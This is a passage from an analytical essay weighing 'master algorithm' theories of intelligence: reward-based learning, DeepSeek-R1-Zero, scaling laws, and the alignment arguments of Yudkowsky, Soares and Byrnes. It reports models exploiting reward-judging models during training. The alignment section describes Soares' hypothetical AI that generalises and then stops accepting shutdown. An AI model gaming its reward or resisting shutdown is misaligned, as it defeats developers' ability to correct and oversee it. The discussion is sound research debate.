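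Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that reward fails to explain knowledge, language, imitation and several other abilities, and connects explanation by reward to radical behaviourism, which explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning agent, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use an internal state. This difference is real, but it means that the internal state, rather than reward, explains most of the agent's behaviour.

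The conjecture is easier to test than the hypothesis, and so far agents that learned from reward alone have not become general assistants. Silver and Sutton, two of the original four authors, conceded in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that such agents never got from simulations, with their closed problems and exact rewards, to the open-ended problems of the real world. Broad ability came instead from pretraining on human text. Silver and colleagues seem to have underestimated learning from a fixed body of data in 2021, when they expected it to work only for problems that the data had already largely solved.

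A defender could count pretraining as innate knowledge, since the 2021 paper allows designers to build some in. But the paper also predicts that agents in rich environments will rely more on learned knowledge, and it gives little hint that they would first be trained on trillions of words of human writing.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Reward worked much better as a second stage of training, after pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the clearest public example. The company made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by taking DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and training it further by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it worked solutions.

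For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Each answer's score was its total reward minus the average for that question, divided by the standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

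After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had told it to.

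DeepSeek then built a more usable model, R1, by adding example conversations, supervised training on other kinds of writing, and rewards based on human preferences.

| Test | What it measures | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | Competition mathematics | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
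| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Quality of general answers | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero did better than the finished model on two of the three examinations, so the finished model's skill at those two did not come from the human examples. But R1-Zero followed instructions poorly and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. Rewarding correct answers made it good at finding them, but produced little else that people want from an assistant. DeepSeek also avoided using models trained to judge answers for reasoning tasks, because the models being trained found ways to exploit them. It considers pure reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no program can reliably check the result.

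This is still better evidence for the reward theory than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because engineers took the method directly from reinforcement learning. But it is not evidence that reward is enough. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select.

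### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether such training teaches a model anything new. They gave models many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that a model with 7 billion weights solved at each stage of training.

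| Training steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on new problems when it had one try at each, but the original model did better when each had 256 tries. After training, a similar model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems, all of them among the 23 that its base model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the model's existing abilities more reliable but slightly narrowed their range. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning extended the range.

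Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, since every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guesses rarely pass the tests. Xumeng Wen and colleagues disagreed in 2025, finding that the trained models stayed ahead when they counted only answers with correct reasoning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that its base model had failed on every try.

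Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified one cause of the limit. Each answer is scored against the average, so if all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. It therefore learns least from the hardest problems. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then added a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, followed by more reinforcement learning, and did this three times. The share rose to 9.8 percentage points above the base models'. So the limit can move, though in this case it moved because of a small amount of outside help.

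*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the best case that reward alone can create abilities, by improving small steps until long chains of them work. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million tries, so a test with 256 tries would almost certainly class it as one the model can't solve. If training on shorter problems raises accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 36 per cent of the time.

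Greater reliability and new ability are then the same thing seen at different scales, which probably resolves much of the dispute. The original finding holds for ordinary training runs on fairly small models, but it does not limit what longer training on a well-chosen range of problems can achieve. The theory still needs a starting point good enough to succeed sometimes.

### The era of experience

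Silver and Sutton now accept that human data gave AI its breadth, but think it also limits AI to what people already know. In the "era of experience" they predict, agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years rather than within single conversations. They would plan with a model of how the world responds, and might reason in ways quite unlike human language.

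Rewards would come from the measurable consequences of an action, not from an expert's opinion of it in advance. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's sleep, heart rate and activity. A neural network would combine such signals according to each user's goal, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time. This is somewhat closer to the position of Vamplew and colleagues, since it starts from many signals and lets people change the priorities.

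"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives as its leading example AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This supports the paper's claim that data from experience can far exceed human data. But AlphaProof still needed human proofs to start from, and few fields have a way of checking answers as reliable as a proof checker.

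Silver and Sutton admit that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene. They hope users could correct a bad reward gradually, before it did serious harm, though they do not promise perfect alignment. Such correction depends on people noticing the problem in time.

Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to CFi.CN's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026). *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply the computing power for reinforcement-learning "superlearners". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes the company's plan as building superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's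 game-playing programs.

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, and considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Investors take the conjecture seriously, as the money and the hiring show, but evidence for it would be an agent that acquired broad abilities from experience without first learning from a large body of human text.

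## Scaled deep learning as a one-principle theory

Scaled deep learning has so far served as the standard for judging other theories, but it is also a candidate master-algorithm theory. Its supporters claim that a single learning procedure produces general intelligence, given a large enough network and enough data and computing power. This claim is at the procedure level and does not specify what the trained network contains.

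### Backpropagation

The procedure is gradient descent, which backpropagation makes computationally practical. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) stated bluntly that "AI today is deep learning, and deep learning is backprop".

A network with only two weights can show how it works. The input is 2. Multiplying it by the first weight, 0.5, gives 1, and multiplying that by the second weight, 3, gives an output of 3. The correct output is 1, so the error is 2 and the loss, the square of the error, is 4.

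1. Backpropagation starts at the output. If the output rises by a tiny amount, the loss rises 4 times as much (twice the error).
2. The second weight multiplies a signal of 1, so a tiny rise in that weight raises the loss 4 × 1 = 4 times as much.
3. The signal passes through the second weight, so a tiny rise in the signal raises the loss 4 × 3 = 12 times as much.
4. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, so a tiny rise in that weight raises the loss 12 × 2 = 24 times as much.

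Gradient descent then lowers each weight by a small fraction of the loss's derivative with respect to that weight. With a fraction of 0.01, the weights become 0.26 and 2.96, the output falls to 1.54 and the loss falls to 0.29. Each derivative calculation reuses the result of the one before it, so a single backward pass gives the derivatives for every weight. Testing the weights one at a time would mean running a modern network billions of times for each step.

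In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks without middle layers could do only very basic things, and nobody knew how to train deeper ones. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train them. Computers took another 26 years to become fast enough for the method to outperform others at image recognition. The 2017 article suggested that the field might already be near the limit of what backpropagation could offer, which turned out to be wrong.

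### "The Bitter Lesson"

That 26-year wait fits the pattern that *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes the program. The examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used much less of this knowledge and much more computation.

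Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving with more computation. He wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so developers should build in only the methods that can discover that complexity. He therefore accepts something like a master algorithm as the procedure for producing a mind, but firmly rejects one as the mechanism by which the resulting mind works.

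Sutton also listed things that developers should stop building in, including simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries. Among the rival theories' systems, Monty builds in assumptions about space, AXIOM about objects and CompressARC about symmetries. Their success with little data is the short-term benefit Sutton describes. If he is right, they will fall behind as computation gets cheaper.

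The argument has two weaknesses. Sutton chose his four examples after the fact, and he did not count general methods that failed to improve with scale. He also set no deadline for general methods to win "eventually", so a field where hand-built knowledge still wins can always be treated as one where they have not won yet. Language models are also an awkward case because they learned grammar and history from text that people wrote, even though nobody coded either into them.

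### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern Branwen responded with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis.

The strong scaling hypothesis is that once developers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern compared such an architecture to the brain as Cannell and Hawkins describe it. He attributed the weak version to DeepMind, which he thought expected to invent a mammalian brain's modules one at a time and then scale up each one.

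Compression theory explains why good prediction requires finding structure. Gwern added a rough account of the order in which a network finds it.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3–4 | Which words exist |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | How to write sentences that begin to make sense |
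| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Everything that helps a person predict text |

A language model's early gains in prediction are large and come from shallow patterns, while later gains are tiny and harder to achieve. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Gwern argues that a large enough model will still learn such skills because it runs out of easier ways to improve. Memorising does not get it much further either. A network can store thousands of sums in less space than a general method of addition would take, but storing every sum on the internet would take more.

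Gwern admitted that this argument had not convinced him until he saw GPT-3's results. He had doubted it because many methods, such as AIXI, solve AI in theory but are useless in practice, and because prediction might have needed more text than exists.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the relation between scale and loss its best-known form. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and fitted the formula

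L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss in nats per token, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

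For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. A predictor with this loss is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The researchers trained a model of this size, Chinchilla, on this many tokens to test their conclusion that earlier models were too large for the amount of text used to train them. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many weights and used about the same computing power, but it was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

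In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a chart and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding one exponent had also worsened the fit. The new estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The table applies both sets of constants to Gopher, Chinchilla and a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and training data.

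| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The totals for the two real models are nearly the same under both sets of constants, but their components differ. Chinchilla is 0.25 nats above the ideal predictor with the first set and only 0.16 with the second. The formula is therefore a poor guide to how much remains to be learned from text. It also becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found this by fitting it to smaller training runs and testing it on larger ones, which used up to 50 times as much computation as any run in the fit.

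The practical advice held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant as budgets grow. The ratio is about 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run.

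### What a falling loss predicts

The law predicts a model's average loss over all tokens, but not which abilities the model will have. As with code length, a rarely needed skill barely affects the average, however important it is. According to the formula, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.03 to 0.06 nats below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla averaged 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, which was more than seven points above Gopher's score.

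In 2020, Gwern calculated that a successor to GPT-3 with 1,000 times the computation would have a loss of about 1.24, down from 1.73, and asked what abilities that would bring. He said he did not know, and knew of nobody who did. He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he gave GPT-2's loss in bits and GPT-3's in nats. In the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter. The correction strengthens his point, since a smaller drop came with the same surprising abilities.

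A sceptical essay from that period, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that the loss would keep falling but denied that larger models would be "smart" in any way GPT-3 was not. This forecast was badly wrong about AI systems in general, but it is harder to dismiss as a forecast about pretraining alone. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that in March 2026 the latest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, when they answered without any extra reasoning.

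A smooth scaling curve is good evidence that more computation will keep improving prediction, and models that predict better tend to score higher on tests. But the curve doesn't show whether a network has found one general method or a million special ones, because both kinds of network can have the same loss.

### What a frontier system of 2026 contains

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model's lifecycle into data preparation, model preparation, training, alignment, inference and evaluation. Next-token prediction is the core of only one of these stages. The table lists the main ingredients of a current system and shows whether each involves further gradient descent on the main model.

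| Ingredient | What it does | Gradient descent? |
|---|---|---|
| Curated data | Developers choose a mix of web pages, books, code and articles, and remove duplicates | No |
| Synthetic data | Models write some of the training material | No |
| Pretraining | The model learns to predict the next token | Yes |
| Instruction tuning | The model learns from examples of requests and good answers | Yes |
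| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model tries problems, and a program rewards correct answers | Yes |
| Long reasoning | The model writes out many steps before it answers | No, though training teaches it |
| Tools | The model runs code, searches the web or operates a computer | No, though training teaches it |
| Harness | Ordinary software decides which earlier work the model can see | No |
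| Teams of agents | Several copies of a model share a job | No |

Some of these make a large difference. Gan and colleagues describe a dataset of heavily filtered web text that produced better models than hand-picked sources did. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed how much reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained model's mathematical ability. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model has an "ultra mode" that delegates work to other agents.

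The harness used to test a model can affect its score as much as its training does. One official test setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of cutting it, raised the model's score on a public set of puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model wrote a sixth as much.

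Developers publish few details about their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without indicating how much each contributed.

### Results in 2026

The puzzles in that comparison come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with them. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores badly.

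| Date | System | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz quotes the November results, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, also reports the perfect score. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. At the same level of effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 98.6 per cent in the adapted one, so about a third of its performance depended on software outside its weights.

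More reasoning also saved money on the standard setup. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 per cent and the test cost $48,000. At maximum effort the test cost $26,000, because a model that thinks longer before each action needs fewer actions. It needed fewer than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

These scores call for some caution because the ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers trained earlier models on many ARC-like puzzles, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's standard colour numbering in its reasoning when the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC-AGI-3's test games are private and designed to differ from the public ones, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even so, nobody has published close to this range of results for a system built on a rival theory.

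Models have done worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked recent models to find a better way to train a model. Their results were compared with a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early result is based on a single method, so it probably reflects the state of models in October 2026 more than any lasting limit.

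### A compact recipe or many inventions?

The list of ingredients can be read as a short recipe that produced a vast amount of learned content. Pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning all use gradient descent to learn. Long reasoning and teams of agents mostly add search, which Sutton recommended alongside learning. Karpathy's 200 lines of Python leave out most of the list, but nothing on the list looks like a hand-built theory of how to think.

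The list can also be read as an accumulation of separate inventions, with scale making each more useful. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) presents the gains on ARC as support for Chollet's hypothesis that general intelligence needs different architectures, not larger models. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the first real progress on these puzzles to reasoning at the time of answering, which did not come from pretraining larger models. It also argues that reasoning models do well only where they have plenty of background knowledge and a way to check their answers exactly, which somebody has to provide for each new field.

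ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of an unfamiliar game as compact logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track what was happening. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of pure deep learning, sees this as support for symbolic AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating", though he added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust the ability is. The finding suggests that explicit symbols are useful for this kind of problem. But if Astra learned to write them, as seems likely, it also supports Sutton, who wanted systems to discover such things for themselves.

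The recipe reading seems closer to how these systems learn, but the recipe has at least two objectives, predicting text and earning reward, and it relies on people to choose the data and write the checks. Gwern's strong hypothesis still holds up fairly well, because he had already imagined a large pretrained model inside an agent that learns by reinforcement on thousands of tasks. In 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes" to that passage. DeepMind's supposed plan of copying the brain module by module did worse.

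The history fits the accumulation reading better. People came up with each item on the list, and Epoch AI's test suggests that they still had to in late 2026. If models begin to come up with the next items themselves, that will be much stronger evidence that the recipe is enough.

### Gwern's case against a master algorithm

Although Gwern defended the scaling hypothesis, he does not believe in a master algorithm. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described intelligence as "search over Turing machines", meaning a search through possible programs. Learning finds a program that works for each problem, and a larger brain or network can search through more and longer programs. The result is a huge number of special cases, which the mind recombines when it meets something new. He pointed out that there is no single spot in the brain where damage removes fluid intelligence. He also said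 that one can typically take a large network and extract a small one that does a particular task equally well.

Gwern's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that his own smart friends seem to have more general "horsepower" rather than a longer list of learned tricks, and that this fits a master algorithm better. Gwern replied that smarter people simply have more computing power for the search.

Gwern's two observations are inconclusive. A general ability spread across the whole brain would also have no single location, and a small network that copies one skill does not show how the large network performs it. His main claim is also very broad, because any computation is a program that some search could have found. A more informative claim would specify how the search works and which programs it finds first.

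He also seems to have underrated part of his own earlier argument. In 2020 he reasoned that if a network had to learn enough slightly different tasks, learning a generic method would be easier than learning each task separately. GPT-6 Astra's success at games it had never seen is what one would expect if training had produced a method like this. A mind could then contain many special cases along with a few fairly general methods for handling new ones.

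Patel's friends are weak evidence for his view too. If a better search improves every skill, people and models that are good at one thing will tend to be good at others, even when the skills share no internal mechanism. Correlations between benchmark scores so far fit both views. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to look for a mechanism that many skills share and see what happens to those skills when it is damaged.

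## Alignment arguments that rest on a unified core

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. Some of the most pessimistic arguments about it assume that a highly capable mind must contain a unified core, meaning one compact, general problem-solving mechanism. In these arguments, a system that acquired the core would become much better at nearly everything without becoming any kinder.

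The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky at first held nearly the opposite view of intelligence.

### From many parts to a few insights

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the search for a single process that would explain the whole mind as one equation can explain many physical effects. He thought general intelligence needs many specialised parts that depend on one another, as the body depends on the heart. Removing the heart stops the whole system rather than just making it less efficient.

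A mind this complicated could still arrive suddenly if it works only when every part is in place, because adding the last part would then make an enormous difference. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence had evolved in roughly this way, from parts that first evolved for other purposes. An abrupt jump therefore does not require a compact core, though later arguments usually combine the two ideas.

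By 2008 Yudkowsky put much more weight on a few discoveries. That autumn he and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world within weeks, a scenario known as "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. One central disagreement was over how much of building a mind depends on large insights and how much on a mass of detail.

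Yudkowsky argued that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. His main evidence was that only humans build technology, even though a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size and has much the same overall anatomy as a chimpanzee's. He thought this "lightly suggests" a threshold, as in a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". He acknowledged that humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago that many separate adaptations could explain the difference.

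Hanson thought content mattered more. He defended Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that Douglas Lenat's team wrote by hand. He also defended Lenat's view that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only English words arranged in structures. Hanson also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools and understood this idea long before others did, but his team never gained a large lead. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones.

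He later compared a mind to New York. Land in and around the city was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised themselves there. A city works because a great many details are right, and nobody expects a deep theory of cities that would let its discoverer build a far better one from scratch.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about feedback. Over 50 years, a bond that pays 10 per cent a year returns five times its price if the owner spends the interest, but the holding grows to 117 times its original value if the owner reinvests it. Yudkowsky expected an AI that improved its own design either to compound its gains like reinvested interest or to run out of improvements almost at once. Hanson answered that economies are full of feedback loops, which usually add up to ordinary exponential growth because other factors limit them.

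Later results partly contradicted both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views of minds. A short learning procedure achieved far more than Cyc, which favours Yudkowsky, but it needed trillions of words of text, which favours Hanson's emphasis on content. Yudkowsky had also suspected that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough to run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one, but nobody has built anything close to that.

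In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson resumed their argument, this time over AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero. The program learned Go entirely from self-play and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design played better without centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero a new tool of this kind but doubted that it was close to the last one needed. Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, because success in one game cannot show how many tools a general mind requires.

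### Deep patterns and the sharp left turn

In a 2021 conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI could become far better than people at science without also becoming dangerous. Ngo thought it might reach that level well before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing shallow problem-solving patterns, which fit a familiar kind of case, from deep ones, which work almost anywhere. Searching for an action that will bring about a chosen result is a deep pattern. A system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, and he thought proving theorems and manipulating people had more in common than outsiders realise.

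Ngo considered GPT-3 some evidence against this, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks but hardly pursued goals. He also gave two reasons why humans might be unusually goal-directed, neither of which applies to a machine trained to prove theorems. The genome passes on so little knowledge that each person has to learn about the world from scratch, and our ancestors spent their time surviving rather than doing mathematics.

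Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He thought a machine might prove a hard conjecture by memorising many shallow patterns and searching very deeply, but he did not expect the same approach to solve alignment. In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures. That fits Ngo's expectations well, but Yudkowsky had also considered it possible.

Yudkowsky was less prepared for language models in general. He told Ngo that GPT-3 fell even further on his side of the debate with Hanson than he had argued, since it generalised more with a simpler design. But he suspected that stacking more layers would not by itself turn GPT-6 into a true general intelligence. In a 2023 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected from that approach. The GPT-6 that OpenAI released in 2026 does not test the original forecast, because its training also included reinforcement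 learning.

Soares gave the argument its best-known form in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it trained on but its good behaviour does not carry over. He argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as many different sums obey the same laws of arithmetic. Systems therefore tend to develop the same general abilities. But this process leaves open which goal those abilities serve, and nothing pulls that goal towards the one the developers wanted.

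Soares imagined a company that trains its AI in video games to accept being shut down, avoid needless damage and answer moral questions correctly. The system does well on every test, then becomes much more general. It still avoids fooling itself, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but it no longer accepts being shut down, since that would get in the way of almost any goal.

Yudkowsky explained the same asymmetry by saying that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. Training corrects a false belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but it has nothing to correct when a wrong goal produces the right behaviour in every training case.

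Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to general readers in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the training process but not the network it produces. They argue that training on hard tasks rewards persistence in reaching goals, and that the goals may be strange ones nobody chose. Their argument requires a general skill at getting results, but that skill could consist of many parts.

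### Five premises and two versions

The argument can be reconstructed as follows.

1. A compact, general mechanism for solving problems exists.
2. AI will acquire it abruptly, not by slow degrees.
3. The mechanism carries ability into domains that the system never trained on.
4. It does not carry good values with it.
5. Safe behaviour in systems that lack the mechanism, or hardly use it, is therefore poor evidence about systems that rely on it.

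No single author states the argument in exactly this form. Yudkowsky asked readers of his conversation with Ngo not to present any point as his main one, because what he says depends on what the other person doubts.

There are also two different ideas of what the core is. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks it is a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and says language models lack it and always will. His existence proof is the human brain. People learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to the brain's design, and a person can learn to control a new kind of robot with a few hours of practice.

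Byrnes guesses that a machine with such an algorithm could reach human level after training on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Once the approach does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over two years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

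Soares thinks training could produce the core inside a network without anyone trying to design it. Thane Ruthenis defends a similar idea in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, though explicitly not on behalf of Soares or Yudkowsky. Ruthenis thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and compares this to Turing-completeness, the ability to perform any computation given enough time and memory.

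The comparison with Turing-completeness is weaker than it looks, because a property can be all-or-nothing in theory while practical ability varies enormously. A slow home computer from 1980 is as Turing-complete as a supercomputer. Ruthenis accepts that a new core might at first have little influence over the rest of the network, and that its effects would take time to appear.

| | Researchers discover the core | Training builds the core |
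|---|---|---|
| What the core is | A learning algorithm | A mechanism inside a trained network |
| Level of the theory | Procedure | Mechanism |
| Today's language models | Lack it and cannot acquire it | Might acquire it, though perhaps not through scale alone |
| Reason for a jump | Little work remains once the algorithm does anything impressive | The mechanism goes from a minor part of the network to the dominant one |
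| Reason values do not follow | The system learns from reward and does not copy people | Training corrects behaviour in tests but leaves the goal open |
| Evidence against it | Language models reach superintelligence without a new algorithm | Systems become fully general with no break in ability or behaviour |

Evidence for one version can be evidence against the other. If scaled-up language models became fully general, Byrnes would be wrong about where the core comes from, but Soares could say that training had found it.

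### Does a compact core exist?

Byrnes relies first on the claim that the cortex is more or less uniform, which the experiments on rewired ferrets support only in part. For readers who doubt that claim, he cites the small size of the genome, which is better evidence for a compact design than for a single algorithm.

Alternatively, researchers may have already found most of the core. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Byrnes thinks language models are missing something fundamental because they get their abilities mainly by imitating text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one, whereas a network trained without grammatical text would not start producing grammar. So people bring more to language than imitation, but the extra ingredient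 could be a general algorithm or, as many linguists would argue, something specific to language.

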